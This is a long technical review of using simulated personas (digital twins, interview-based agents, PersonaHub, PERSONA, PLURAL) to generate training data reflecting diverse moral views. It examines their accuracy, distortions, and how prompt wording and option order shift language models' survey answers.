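Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. To score accuracy, they divided the average gap between person and twin by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.833.

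| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic labels | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from the full set of answers were not significantly more accurate than twins built from labels, but they did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins who do so too. Suppose two people with the same labels answer 2 and 4. Label-based twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is wrong by one point, but only the full twins get the order right. The correlation was still weak at about 0.2, roughly the same as between height and intelligence. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

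Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping.** Full twins' answers were closer to those of label-based personas than to those of the people they represented.
- **Uneven representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
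- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins showed near-perfect knowledge and made fewer of the usual human errors of judgement.

The correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Many moral questions are of this kind, so their correlations may be lower than the average.

Pew's experiment with twins of its survey panellists was also disappointing. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, with particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal, according to Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. In the retirement study, however, about 175 answers per person partly restored the variety that labels had lost. Its questions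 were all on one subject, while the twins in Peng and colleagues' experiment faced many new ones.

Survey answers also raise a privacy problem, even without names. In Wang and colleagues' Pew sample, four demographic labels singled out 0.1% of respondents, and eight survey answers singled out 18%. Together they singled out 90%. A developer who puts such personas into training prompts would train the model on records of identifiable people.

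### Interviews

In an interview, the nurse can explain herself:

> Mom never complained, but I watched her get old in one year. I'd never ask my girls to do that for me. If it were Mom, I'd find her a good place, and I'd feel guilty about it every day.

Her survey answer recorded mild disagreement. The interview adds a reason, and a feeling of guilt that pulls the other way.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used interviews to build agents that simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script by sociologists that covered life history and social issues, and asked follow-up questions. Each time an agent responds, the model receives the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, with an instruction to imitate them. The participants also completed the General Social Survey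 (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test, economic games and five experiments, then repeated them all two weeks later.

The study is best known for an accuracy of 85%, but the agents did not get 85% of the answers right. They matched 68.85% of people's survey answers. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later only 81.25% of the time, and the reported figure is the ratio of the two:

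68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, because a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that people change at random, but it also makes weak methods look good. The team has since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that closely resembled the interview. In the revised results, giving the most common answer to every question would score 75% by the same method. A stricter measure takes each persona's improvement in accuracy over the most common answer and divides it by the improvement needed to match people's own consistency. For interviews, that is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 50%.

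| Source of the answers | Correct | Correct, divided by 79.5% | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Labels | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Labels were almost useless for predicting individuals, while an interview or a set of survey answers helped a great deal. The revision also changes two original conclusions. Interviews had outperformed survey answers in an early test on 100 participants, but the two now perform equally well. Interviews had also seemed to make accuracy more even across political and racial groups. In the new results, interviews alone did not significantly narrow the political gap in accuracy, and they widened the racial gap by 1.8 percentage points.

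Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, and combining interviews with survey answers reduced them by a median of 53.5% compared with labels. For example, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for label-based personas and 0.38 for the combined ones. Richer personas therefore reduce the tendency to make conservatives conservative about everything, but they don't remove it. The combined personas also agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no information about anyone 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found that their twins agreed more often with such a simulation than with the real person.

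The results most likely conflict because the studies differed in how close the new questions were to the information in the persona. Park and colleagues' agents mostly predicted social attitudes from interviews about people's lives and opinions, or from answers to other questions in the same survey. The interviews contained the explicit answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Richer personas didn't help predict choices in the economic games, where people divided real money. Average errors with those personas were 0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone.

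Other recent work suggests that the gains are hard to reproduce. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reviews several follow-up studies. In one, richer personas mostly reproduced the average answer to each question and added little about the individual. In another, having a language model ask people about their preferences brought no significant gain in the moral domain. The transcripts of Park and colleagues' original interviews are not public, so outside researchers can't easily use them to settle the matter. After collecting the data, three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

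Interviews may not need to last two hours. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the shortened transcripts kept about three quarters of the gain over labels. But the remaining text came from all parts of a long conversation, and a real 24-minute interview might do worse. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, about $63,000 in total.

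### Personas for variety and personas for accuracy

A persona that makes a model's answers more varied doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Yao's experiment measured only variety. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and AI ethics. They answered without a persona and as 20 invented people, at four levels of detail:

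- an occupation in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher";
- the occupation plus name, age, race, gender and location;
- further labels, including education, income, religion and politics, for about 60 words in all;
- the same labels plus a life story of about 150 words.

Another model split the answers into separate opinions, and Yao measured how far apart these were in meaning. On most models, the occupation alone produced most of the total gain in variety. Adding name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety on three of the seven models, and the further labels changed almost nothing. The life story helped slightly. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a broad range of associations, while a list of attributes pushes the model towards a stereotype. Human judges compared 42 pairs of answers and also tended to find the occupation-only answers broader, but the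 difference wasn't statistically significant.

Adding more personas widened the range of opinions more than adding detail to each one. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group didn't appear in another. Random halves of the answers generated without personas differed by about 30%. Asking for diverse perspectives had little effect, as did raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Interviewing personas one at a time brought out largely different opinions from having them talk in groups.

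Going from no persona to a full life story increased the average distance between opinions by only 13.6%. Yao also warns that off-topic or implausible opinions could score well on the measures.

For an Overton pluralistic model, a developer could therefore start with many one-sentence personas, or with deliberately varied ones from Persona Generators, and then check which of the resulting views real people hold. A steerable or distributional model needs to match particular people, so the developer should use survey answers or interviews on the moral questions the model will face. If money is short, existing surveys can cover large groups, and interviews are most worth paying for in small communities that surveys barely reach. Interviews also record people's reasons, which most survey answers leave out, although accuracy scores don't measure this.

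| Persona | Cost | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Almost nothing | Yao: one occupation gives most of the gain in variety. Park and colleagues: barely more accurate than the commonest answer | The model follows the label and misses or reverses differences in attitudes |
| Backstory | Computing time and access to a base model | Moon and colleagues: closer to human answers than labels in four of six comparisons | Invented details skew opinions, and small groups get poor matches |
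| Survey answers | About two and a half hours per person for a new survey like Twin-2K-500 | Park and colleagues: 69.3% correct, against 60.4% for labels. Peng and colleagues: no significant gain in accuracy on new tasks | Twins vary too little, and the answers can identify people |
| Interview | $60 per person, including surveys | Park and colleagues: 69.4% correct, or 72.8% with survey answers added | Little or no gain on questions far from what the interview covered |

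## Generating training examples from personas

Developers can use a persona to shape the question in a training example, the answer, or the judgment of which answer is better. PersonaHub uses personas mainly for questions, and the PERSONA testbed uses them for answers. PLURAL uses real survey respondents for all three.

### Varied questions from a billion personas

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, wanted a model to write millions of different problems and requests. Since models repeat themselves when given the same prompt, they needed a different prompt for each example. To vary the prompts, they built a collection of personas called PersonaHub.

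1. **Personas from texts.** A language model reads a web page and describes someone who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A guideline on giving injections to children yields a paediatric nurse.
2. **Personas from other personas.** Some people, such as young children and beggars, are hard to infer from web pages. The model therefore also describes people who have a close relationship with an existing persona. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child in her care. The team repeated this step six times.
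3. **Removing duplicates.** The team discarded descriptions that were nearly identical to others in wording or meaning, which left 1,015,863,523 personas.
4. **Prompting.** The developer adds a persona to a request such as "Create a math problem". To imitate users, the model guesses what the persona might ask an AI system. Showing it a few real requests, each with a persona inferred from it, makes the guesses more realistic.

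Prompting with personas varies the tasks but not necessarily the values. When asked for a maths problem with a linguist in mind, the model wrote one about how often people say "thank you" in conversation. That problem has the same answer whoever asks it, and GPT-4o wrote the solutions without any persona. Ge and colleagues argue that a billion personas can reach almost every perspective a model contains, but their evidence comes from maths. Pairs of personas with a similarity of 0.9 mostly led to problems with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.75. The problems became more alike when the prompt specified finance and probability as the subject. A prompt that sets out a moral dilemma specifies much more than the subject, so the persona may make even less difference.

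The personas also contain little that would predict moral views. Most are one or two sentences about work and interests, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the personas lack family backgrounds and life experiences. Agarwal and colleagues found only about 1,300 personas in PersonaHub that mention India.

Questions generated from personas may also be less varied than questions people write. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compressed sets of prompts to compare their variety, since repetitive text shrinks more. PersonaHub's prompts shrank by a factor of 2.84, compared with 2.47 and 2.58 for two sets written by people. The team then had models answer 100 creative writing prompts as different personas. Cutting each persona description to its first clause, such as "a PR manager", did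 not noticeably change how varied the answers were. With Llama 3.3 70B, a word limit reduced repetition more than a persona did. These tests mostly measure wording, but the results are consistent with Yao's finding that an occupation alone produces most of the gain in varied opinions.

Using personas may still be better than using none. According to *PIKA* (2025), which describes a data set of difficult prompts, leaving personas out of generation made the prompts much easier and less diverse. Both results could be true, because a short persona may provide most of the benefit. If so, more elaborate collections such as *MatrAIx* (2026), which has 8.3 billion records with up to 1,290 fields each, would add little unless the extra fields change what the personas say.

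### Answers rewritten for a simulated person

Castricato and colleagues built the PERSONA testbed to study disagreement about values. Its 1,586 census-based personas draw on 33 attributes, including religion, politics, personality and "defining quirks". One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is liberal and a keen gardener. Another is a ten-year-old girl listed as too young to have political views.

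The questions come from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people in many countries had with language models. Castricato and colleagues discarded prompts that had no question mark or fewer than five words, then had GPT-4 remove those unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 of 8,011 prompts, of which 868 were set aside for testing. The researchers paired prompts with personas at random. In the original conversations people chose their own topics, so a model trained on them might learn which groups talk about which subjects instead of what each group thinks. Random pairing avoids this, although it assigns political questions to the ten-year-old persona.

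For each pairing, GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing the persona. This becomes the dispreferred answer. GPT-4 then reads the persona, lists what would and wouldn't appeal to that person, and rewrites the answer accordingly. The rewritten version becomes the preferred answer. Each persona gets 200 such pairs, so the total is

1,586 × 200 = 317,200.

Half of them are for training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) has since provided 6 million census-based personas, but a developer would still have to generate the answers.

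The prompts for the rewritten answers have a serious flaw. They describe every persona as preferring short answers and hating long ones, and they require the new version to be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, the preferred answer is the shorter one in every pair. A model trained on these pairs with DPO could then do well by learning to be brief, without learning anything about the gardener's or the girl's values.

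The testbed's own checks don't show whether the answers match real people's views. When GPT-4 judged the pairs while playing the persona, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time, but it had written that answer to please the same persona. Castricato and colleagues also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas. Cohen's kappa between their choices and GPT-4's was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants were also playing a role. Their agreement with GPT-4 shows that people and models imagine a liberal Filipino American gardener, for example, in similar ways, and both could be relying on the same stereotype.

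### From a survey respondent to 205 examples

Agarwal and colleagues started with the Integrated Values Survey, which contains answers from face-to-face interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. One respondent in PLURAL is a Brazilian woman in her fifties who left school after lower secondary education and lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. Her answers pass through four steps.

1. **Grouping the questions.** The survey file stores every question separately, even if interviewers asked several together. Agarwal and colleagues put them back into 59 groups. For example, one group asks which qualities children should learn, such as independence or obedience. Related answers give a clearer picture of her priorities than single ones.

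2. **Keeping beliefs about what people ought to do.** The team used a classification by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. *Prescriptive* beliefs concern how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. *Descriptive* beliefs concern how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. *Primitive* beliefs are basic convictions such as belief in God, and the team also put personal practices such as attending religious services in this category. Two researchers labelled the groups independently and agreed on 79.7% of them. They kept the 35 groups that either had labelled prescriptive, added 6 after discussion and dropped 18, leaving 41.

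3. **Writing the triplets.** For each group, a language model receives the woman's demographic profile, the questions and her answers. In a single response it writes five different situations in which she might ask an AI for advice, each with a preferred and a dispreferred reply. The instructions ask for specific, realistic situations and tell the model to take sides. In one, her colleagues are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents at their factory in a month. The preferred reply is against joining, and the dispreferred reply is in favour.

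4. **Expanding the replies.** The replies from step 3 are short, so a second prompt turns each into a full, persuasive answer. The finished preferred reply warns that she could lose her job, and suggests complaining to the company or a government safety agency instead.

Filtering out religious belief and practice makes the triplets more relevant to advice, but it also removes a source of many people's moral reasons. The prompt for the expansion step contains only the question and the position to defend, not the woman's profile or survey answers, so the model has to invent most of the argument. She might oppose unofficial strikes because they break the rules, or because she fears violence, but the finished reply is mainly about her job and her family's security. The reply also refers to "the position you've shared", a leftover from the generating process, although she hasn't shared one.

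The model can also invent facts about the respondent. Another example is based on an Indian man over 60 with less than a primary education. In the generated question, he is a farmer whose family has grown rice in their village for generations, and he asks whether to switch crops during a drought. But the profile printed with the example lists no occupation and places him in a city of at least 100,000 people. The village and the rice farming may therefore reflect a stereotype of elderly Indians with little schooling.

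Each respondent should yield 41 × 5 = 205 triplets, so the whole data set should contain

2,000 × 41 × 5 = 410,000.

Agarwal and colleagues give a total of about 500,000 and don't explain the difference. The sizes of their training sets suggest 410,000 is closer. For each of the five countries they studied, they dropped prompts longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), set aside 5% of the rest for validation and trained on the remaining 17,400 to 18,884 triplets. Adding back the 5% gives about 18,300 to 19,900. If each country started with 20,500 triplets, as the calculation implies, the length limit removed 3% to 11% of them. Starting with 25,000 would mean it removed 20% to 27%, which seems too many for prompts of only a few sentences.

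### What the persona should control

| Pipeline | Who asks the question | Who shapes the answers | What decides the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaHub | A simulated persona | A model, usually without a persona | Nothing, since there are no pairs |
| PERSONA | A real user | GPT-4, rewriting for a persona | An assumption that the persona likes the rewritten answer |
| PLURAL | A simulated version of a real respondent | A model arguing for and against the respondent's position | The respondent's survey answers |

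If personas write only the questions, the new model learns to help many kinds of people but may give them all the same moral advice. The model may also learn less about the intended subject, because personas can make questions less relevant to it. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), which studies simulated shoppers, treats it as an open question whether the variety personas add stays faithful to the intended content.

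Letting personas shape the answers introduces moral disagreement, which is easier for a model to learn when different personas answer the same questions. In the PERSONA testbed, each of the 3,000 training questions goes to an average of about 79 personas. In PLURAL, each respondent has different questions. The situations are more natural, but the data rarely shows how two people would respond to the same one. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving some of PLURAL's questions to several respondents whose survey answers differ.

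A third possibility is to have personas choose between ready-made answers. This takes few resources, but it works only if the answers differ in ways that matter to the personas. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models, and found that the people's preferences varied much more than the models' responses. If the candidate answers all express similar values, neither people nor accurate personas can show that they hold different values by choosing between them. Prompting the model for deliberately different answers greatly improved what alignment methods could learn from the choices.

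The two answers in a pair should also differ as little as possible except in their values. PLURAL does this better than the PERSONA testbed. PLURAL prompts for a strong, value-based argument on each side and puts both answers through the same expansion step. In the PERSONA testbed, the preferred answer gets an extra round of criticism and editing, so it may differ in quality as well as length.

Developers must also decide whether to use one generating model or several. Castricato and colleagues used only GPT-4, so that differences in ability between models wouldn't obscure the differences between personas. Agarwal and colleagues chose at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 to reduce the influence of any one model's biases. Random choice matters because if one model wrote all the Brazilian examples and another all the Japanese ones, differences in the models' styles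 could be mistaken for cultural differences. But using several models may preserve variety in wording more than variety in meaning, as *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found. In that study, training on synthetic data also removed safety guardrails, and data from several large models was among the worst for this.

All of PLURAL is in English, although most of its respondents speak other languages. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a model can be fluent in a language and still express foreign values, and that using one language isolates the values from differences in wording. Using only English also makes the data easier to check, since a program could otherwise identify the Brazilians by their Portuguese. The drawback is that the data has no examples of speakers of other languages asking for advice in the language they would probably use. Some concepts survive as loanwords, such as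 the Japanese *meiwaku*, which means causing trouble for others. It remains unclear whether a model trained on these examples would express the same values when someone writes to it in Portuguese or Japanese.

### Checking the finished data

To check whether differences between countries had survived the conversion into triplets, Agarwal and colleagues had a classifier predict each respondent's country. For the synthetic data, they turned each answer into a vector *e* that represents its meaning and gave the classifier one vector for each respondent *i*:

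*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = average of [*e*(preferred answer) − *e*(dispreferred answer)] over that respondent's triplets.

Both answers in a triplet are about the same situation, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of the setting and leave the difference in values. The classifier reached 78.0% accuracy with the resulting vectors, compared with 89.4% with the raw survey answers.

This shows that the triplets contain information about the country, but not where that information came from. The generating model receives the respondent's country as well as the survey answers. If it ignored the answers and made every Indian defer to elders and every Brazilian put friends first, the classifier could reach 100%, because a consistent stereotype is easier to recognise than a varied population. A cultural detail that appears only in the preferred answers would also survive the subtraction.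 A better test would be to generate triplets from a Brazilian's survey answers with "India" in the profile, much as Wang and colleagues shuffled demographic labels. If the classifier then predicted India, the information would be coming mainly from the country label.

The team also checked whether respondents within each country differed from one another as much in the synthetic data as in the survey. In each data set, they measured the distance between every pair of respondents from the same country. The distances have different scales in the two data sets, so they divided each distance by the average for its data set. The resulting distributions differed by only about 5% of the average distance.

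That is good evidence that the pipeline didn't flatten one country much more than another. But dividing by the average hides any flattening that affects everyone equally. If the synthetic respondents were all half as far apart as the real ones, the averages would halve too and the result would be the same. The check also doesn't confirm that the right people are close together. If two Brazilians swapped their sets of triplets, the distribution of distances would not change.

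The team checked for repeated templates by grouping respondents with similar demographics and values, such as elderly Japanese men who put family first, and comparing the questions the models had written for them. Only 3.3% of 150,070 question pairs had a similarity above 0.75. Two questions at that threshold were about going to war for Zimbabwe, one from a farmer's child with elderly parents and the other from a mother who supports her family. The models therefore didn't simply reuse a few questions, but they could still have reused a few arguments, because the team didn't compare the answers in this check.

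Finally, the researchers read 50 triplets themselves. They judged 98% to be faithful to the respondent's survey answers and found that 78% mentioned the respondent's demographic details. They also found a few cultural mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Since one triplet in the sample of 50 was unfaithful, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, or some 40,000 triplets in a data set of 410,000. A faithful triplet recommends what the respondent's answers imply, but it may do so for reasons the respondent would reject.

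## Testing whether answers survive changes of wording, order and format

The order of the answer options and the exact wording of a question should not affect a persona's answers. If reversing the options changes the answers as much as changing the persona's religion does, the data reflects how the prompt was written rather than whom it describes. A developer should test for this first, because the later tests compare personas with each other or with real people, and an effect of the prompt could be mistaken for a difference between groups. The test is also easy to run because it needs no human answers.

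The risk that wording, order or format will change the answers depends on how the developer generates the data. In PLURAL, a real respondent's survey answers determine which side the preferred reply takes, so new wording should affect the reply's arguments more than its position. In the PERSONA testbed, GPT-4 infers what the persona would like, so the prompt has more influence. The risk is greatest when personas choose between ready-made answers, because the answers must appear in some order and that order can influence the choice.

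### Early studies of order and forced choice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey on matters such as income and health insurance. They measured how much probability each model gave to each option's letter, then repeated this with the options in other orders. Their measure of "A-bias" for a question with *k* options is

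*P*(the model chooses A, averaged over all orders) − 1/*k*.

A model that responded only to the content of the options would score 0, while one that chose A 55% of the time among four options would score 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. All 43 models had a substantial bias. Averaging over the option orders removed this bias, but the base models then gave almost equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more between questions, yet even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

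This result also casts doubt on claims about whose opinions a model represents. A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied forced choice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by giving ten models an online political test with 62 propositions and no neutral option. When the prompt didn't require a choice, four models never gave a valid answer. When it did, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions across ten near-identical wordings. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

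The researchers then asked for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. If a developer checks personas with a multiple-choice survey and then has them write essays for training data, the essays may therefore express different views from the ones the developer checked.

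### Tests on newer models

The main experiments in those two studies didn't use personas, and the models are now old. Later models are steadier but still sensitive to such changes. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models. They asked each question in its original form and with ten kinds of change, 25 times per version. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases from 5% to about 2,000%. Reversing the options left the distribution of answers unchanged on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and none for the smallest Llama model. This standard is strict, since one different answer in 25 counts as a change.

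*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a later version of that study, in which almost all of the 18 models favoured the last option. Earlier models had favoured the letter A, which usually comes first. A developer therefore can't correct for option order with a fixed adjustment and should randomise it instead.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) judged the size of such shifts by comparing them with differences between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the scale, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, countries typically differed from the international average by 0.114 (one standard deviation), and these changes often moved a model's answers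 further than that.

Two other experiments by Khan and colleagues bear on moral data. The first revisited an earlier study, which found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They reproduced this pattern with a scale that had no neutral point, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison between 11 countries. In the second experiment, models compared job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. This matters because training examples usually contain reasons, while survey tests usually ask only for a number.

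The researchers also told the models to answer as people from each country would. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Using an optimiser to tune the prompts on example answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap between the models and people may come from comparing a model's single answer to each question with a whole country's opinion.

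### How the prompt introduces the persona

The wording of the persona itself can matter too. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, crossed three ways of assigning a role with three ways of signalling identity:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Role | "You are…"; "Think of…"; a short exchange in which an interviewer asks for the persona's race and gender |
| Identity | A name, such as "Ms. Garcia"; a label, such as "a Hispanic woman"; a form-like entry with the category and its value |

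The interview here only presents labels and contains nothing from a real conversation. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as each persona and answered 100 Pew survey questions.

Names and the interview format both made the self-descriptions less stereotyped. For the survey questions, only the interview format clearly helped, on four of the five models. On the best model, OLMo-2-7B, it reduced the average distance between the model's answers and human answers from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt used labels; random answers had a distance of 0.25. Some effects on free text were much larger. OLMo-2-32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when told "You are" a Hispanic person, but none when the same labels appeared in the interview format.

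The interview format more often led models to drop the role and answer as an AI, and Gemma 3 27B did so every time for some personas. Using names to convey demographics can also fail. One model turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname was meant to signal a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris.

Lutz and colleagues also tried a second phrasing of every prompt, which made less difference than names or the interview format. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* likewise found only a modest effect from rewording the instruction to answer in character. Wording the description of a persona's values to discourage the model from inferring other views from them mattered more. These results can be consistent with the contradictions that Röttger and colleagues found, because the measures differ. A score averaged over many questions can stay the same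 while individual answers reverse in opposite directions and cancel out. Each of those answers becomes an example in training data, so a developer should count the reversals as well as the average shift.

### Stated opinions and actual answers

Response format also affects how varied a group appears. A developer can ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each option, or can have it answer as a member of the group and look at the probabilities of its answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the two methods on World Values Survey questions for 66 countries and regions. With personas in the prompt, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions, averaged over three models.

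The stated percentages were closer to human opinion than the answer probabilities were, scoring 0.843 to 0.875 against 0.765 to 0.804, where 1 is a perfect match. They did better because their spread was closer to that of human answers; the two methods were about equally good at finding a country's most common answer. On a measure of spread where 0 means everyone chooses the same option and 1 means an even split, people scored 0.766, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51.

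Suppose a model states that 60% of Brazilians agree with a proposition, but gives "agree" a probability of 97% when it answers as a Brazilian (these numbers are invented). A developer who generates 100 answers will get about 97 that agree. To preserve the minority view, the developer could instead tell the model to write 60 answers in favour and 40 against. This relies on the stated percentages being right, and they can look more accurate than they are. Mongolia was the second-closest match, out of 66 countries and regions, to the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B stated without any persona, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The match was close because Mongolians were split almost evenly across the options.

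Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three data sets, averaging raised agreement with the model's own most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the distance from human opinion from 28.8% to 33.8%. The average therefore describes the model better, but it isn't an improvement for a developer who wants to reproduce human views.

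### Comparing the persona's effect with the prompt's

A developer can measure all these influences in one experiment by running every persona with every version of the prompt.

1. Choose questions like those in the planned data. Include some pairs of personas that differ in a single trait, such as religion.
2. Write several paraphrases of each question and have a person check that they mean the same.
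3. Vary the order of the options, include or omit a neutral option, and ask for both a choice and free text.
4. Generate several answers for each combination, each in a new conversation.
5. Put the answers on one scale. A second model can classify free text as agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4's classifications matched human labels 99% to 100% of the time in the test by Röttger and colleagues.
6. Split the variance of the answers into a part due to the persona, a part due to the prompt and a remainder.

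The last step treats the average answer of persona *p* to prompt version *c* as

*y*<sub>*pc*</sub> = *m* + *a*<sub>*p*</sub> + *b*<sub>*c*</sub> + *d*<sub>*pc*</sub>,

where *m* is the overall average, *a*<sub>*p*</sub> is how far the persona's average lies from it, and *b*<sub>*c*</sub> is how far the prompt version's average lies from it. The remainder, *d*<sub>*pc*</sub>, is large when a prompt affects some personas differently from others.

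The following invented numbers show how strongly three personas agree, on a scale from 0 to 100, that people should give up a job to care for a parent.

| Persona | Original | Options reversed | Reworded | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | 74 | 74 | 68 | 64 | 70 |
| Student | 48 | 64 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Nurse | 28 | 48 | 28 | 16 | 30 |
| Average | 50 | 62 | 46 | 42 | 50 |

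The persona averages differ from 50 by 20, 0 and −20, so the variance due to persona is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3 ≈ 266.7. The prompt averages differ from 50 by 0, 12, −4 and −8, so the variance due to prompt is (0 + 144 + 16 + 64) / 4 = 56. The variance of all twelve cells is 340, leaving 17.3 for the remainder. The persona therefore accounts for 78% of the variance, the prompt for 16% and the remainder for 5%.

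Reversing the options moved the nurse's score by 20 points, as much as the original gap between her and the student, even though these shares look reassuring. If the developer had used the original order for the student and the reversed order for the nurse, both would have scored 48, hiding their disagreement. Giving every persona the same mixture of orders and wordings prevents this. It doesn't fix questions with a large remainder, where the ranking of the personas depends on the prompt, so the developer should rewrite or drop them.

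The persona's share of the variance also depends on which personas the developer picks. A communist and a monarchist will differ under almost any wording, so comparing them makes the prompt's effect look small. Pairs that differ only in religion give a harder test and address the original worry directly. The share also depends on the task. According to *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), earlier research found that personas explain a sizeable share of the variance when models fill in surveys, but have only a limited effect when models label texts. A good result on a questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on essays or on judgments of ready-made answers.

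A model that always returns the same option can also seem more reliable than it is. In experiments by Lutz and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. Repeating the prompt in those cases would almost always produce the same answer, but a different order could still change it.

### The reply that people are inconsistent too

Survey researchers have long known that question order affects people's answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Park and colleagues' participants also changed some of their survey answers within two weeks. A persona whose answers never changed would be less human, so it may seem unfair to treat every change as a failure.

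This reply would be stronger if models shifted where people do, but the evidence that they do is weak. According to Rupprecht and colleagues, people tend to favour early options when they read a survey and late ones when they hear it, but the models they tested favoured the last option in written questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models preferred the letter A even when it labelled an option further down the list, whereas people usually prefer whichever option comes first. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that presentation order in a task about gender and professions had no significant effect on people but large effects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

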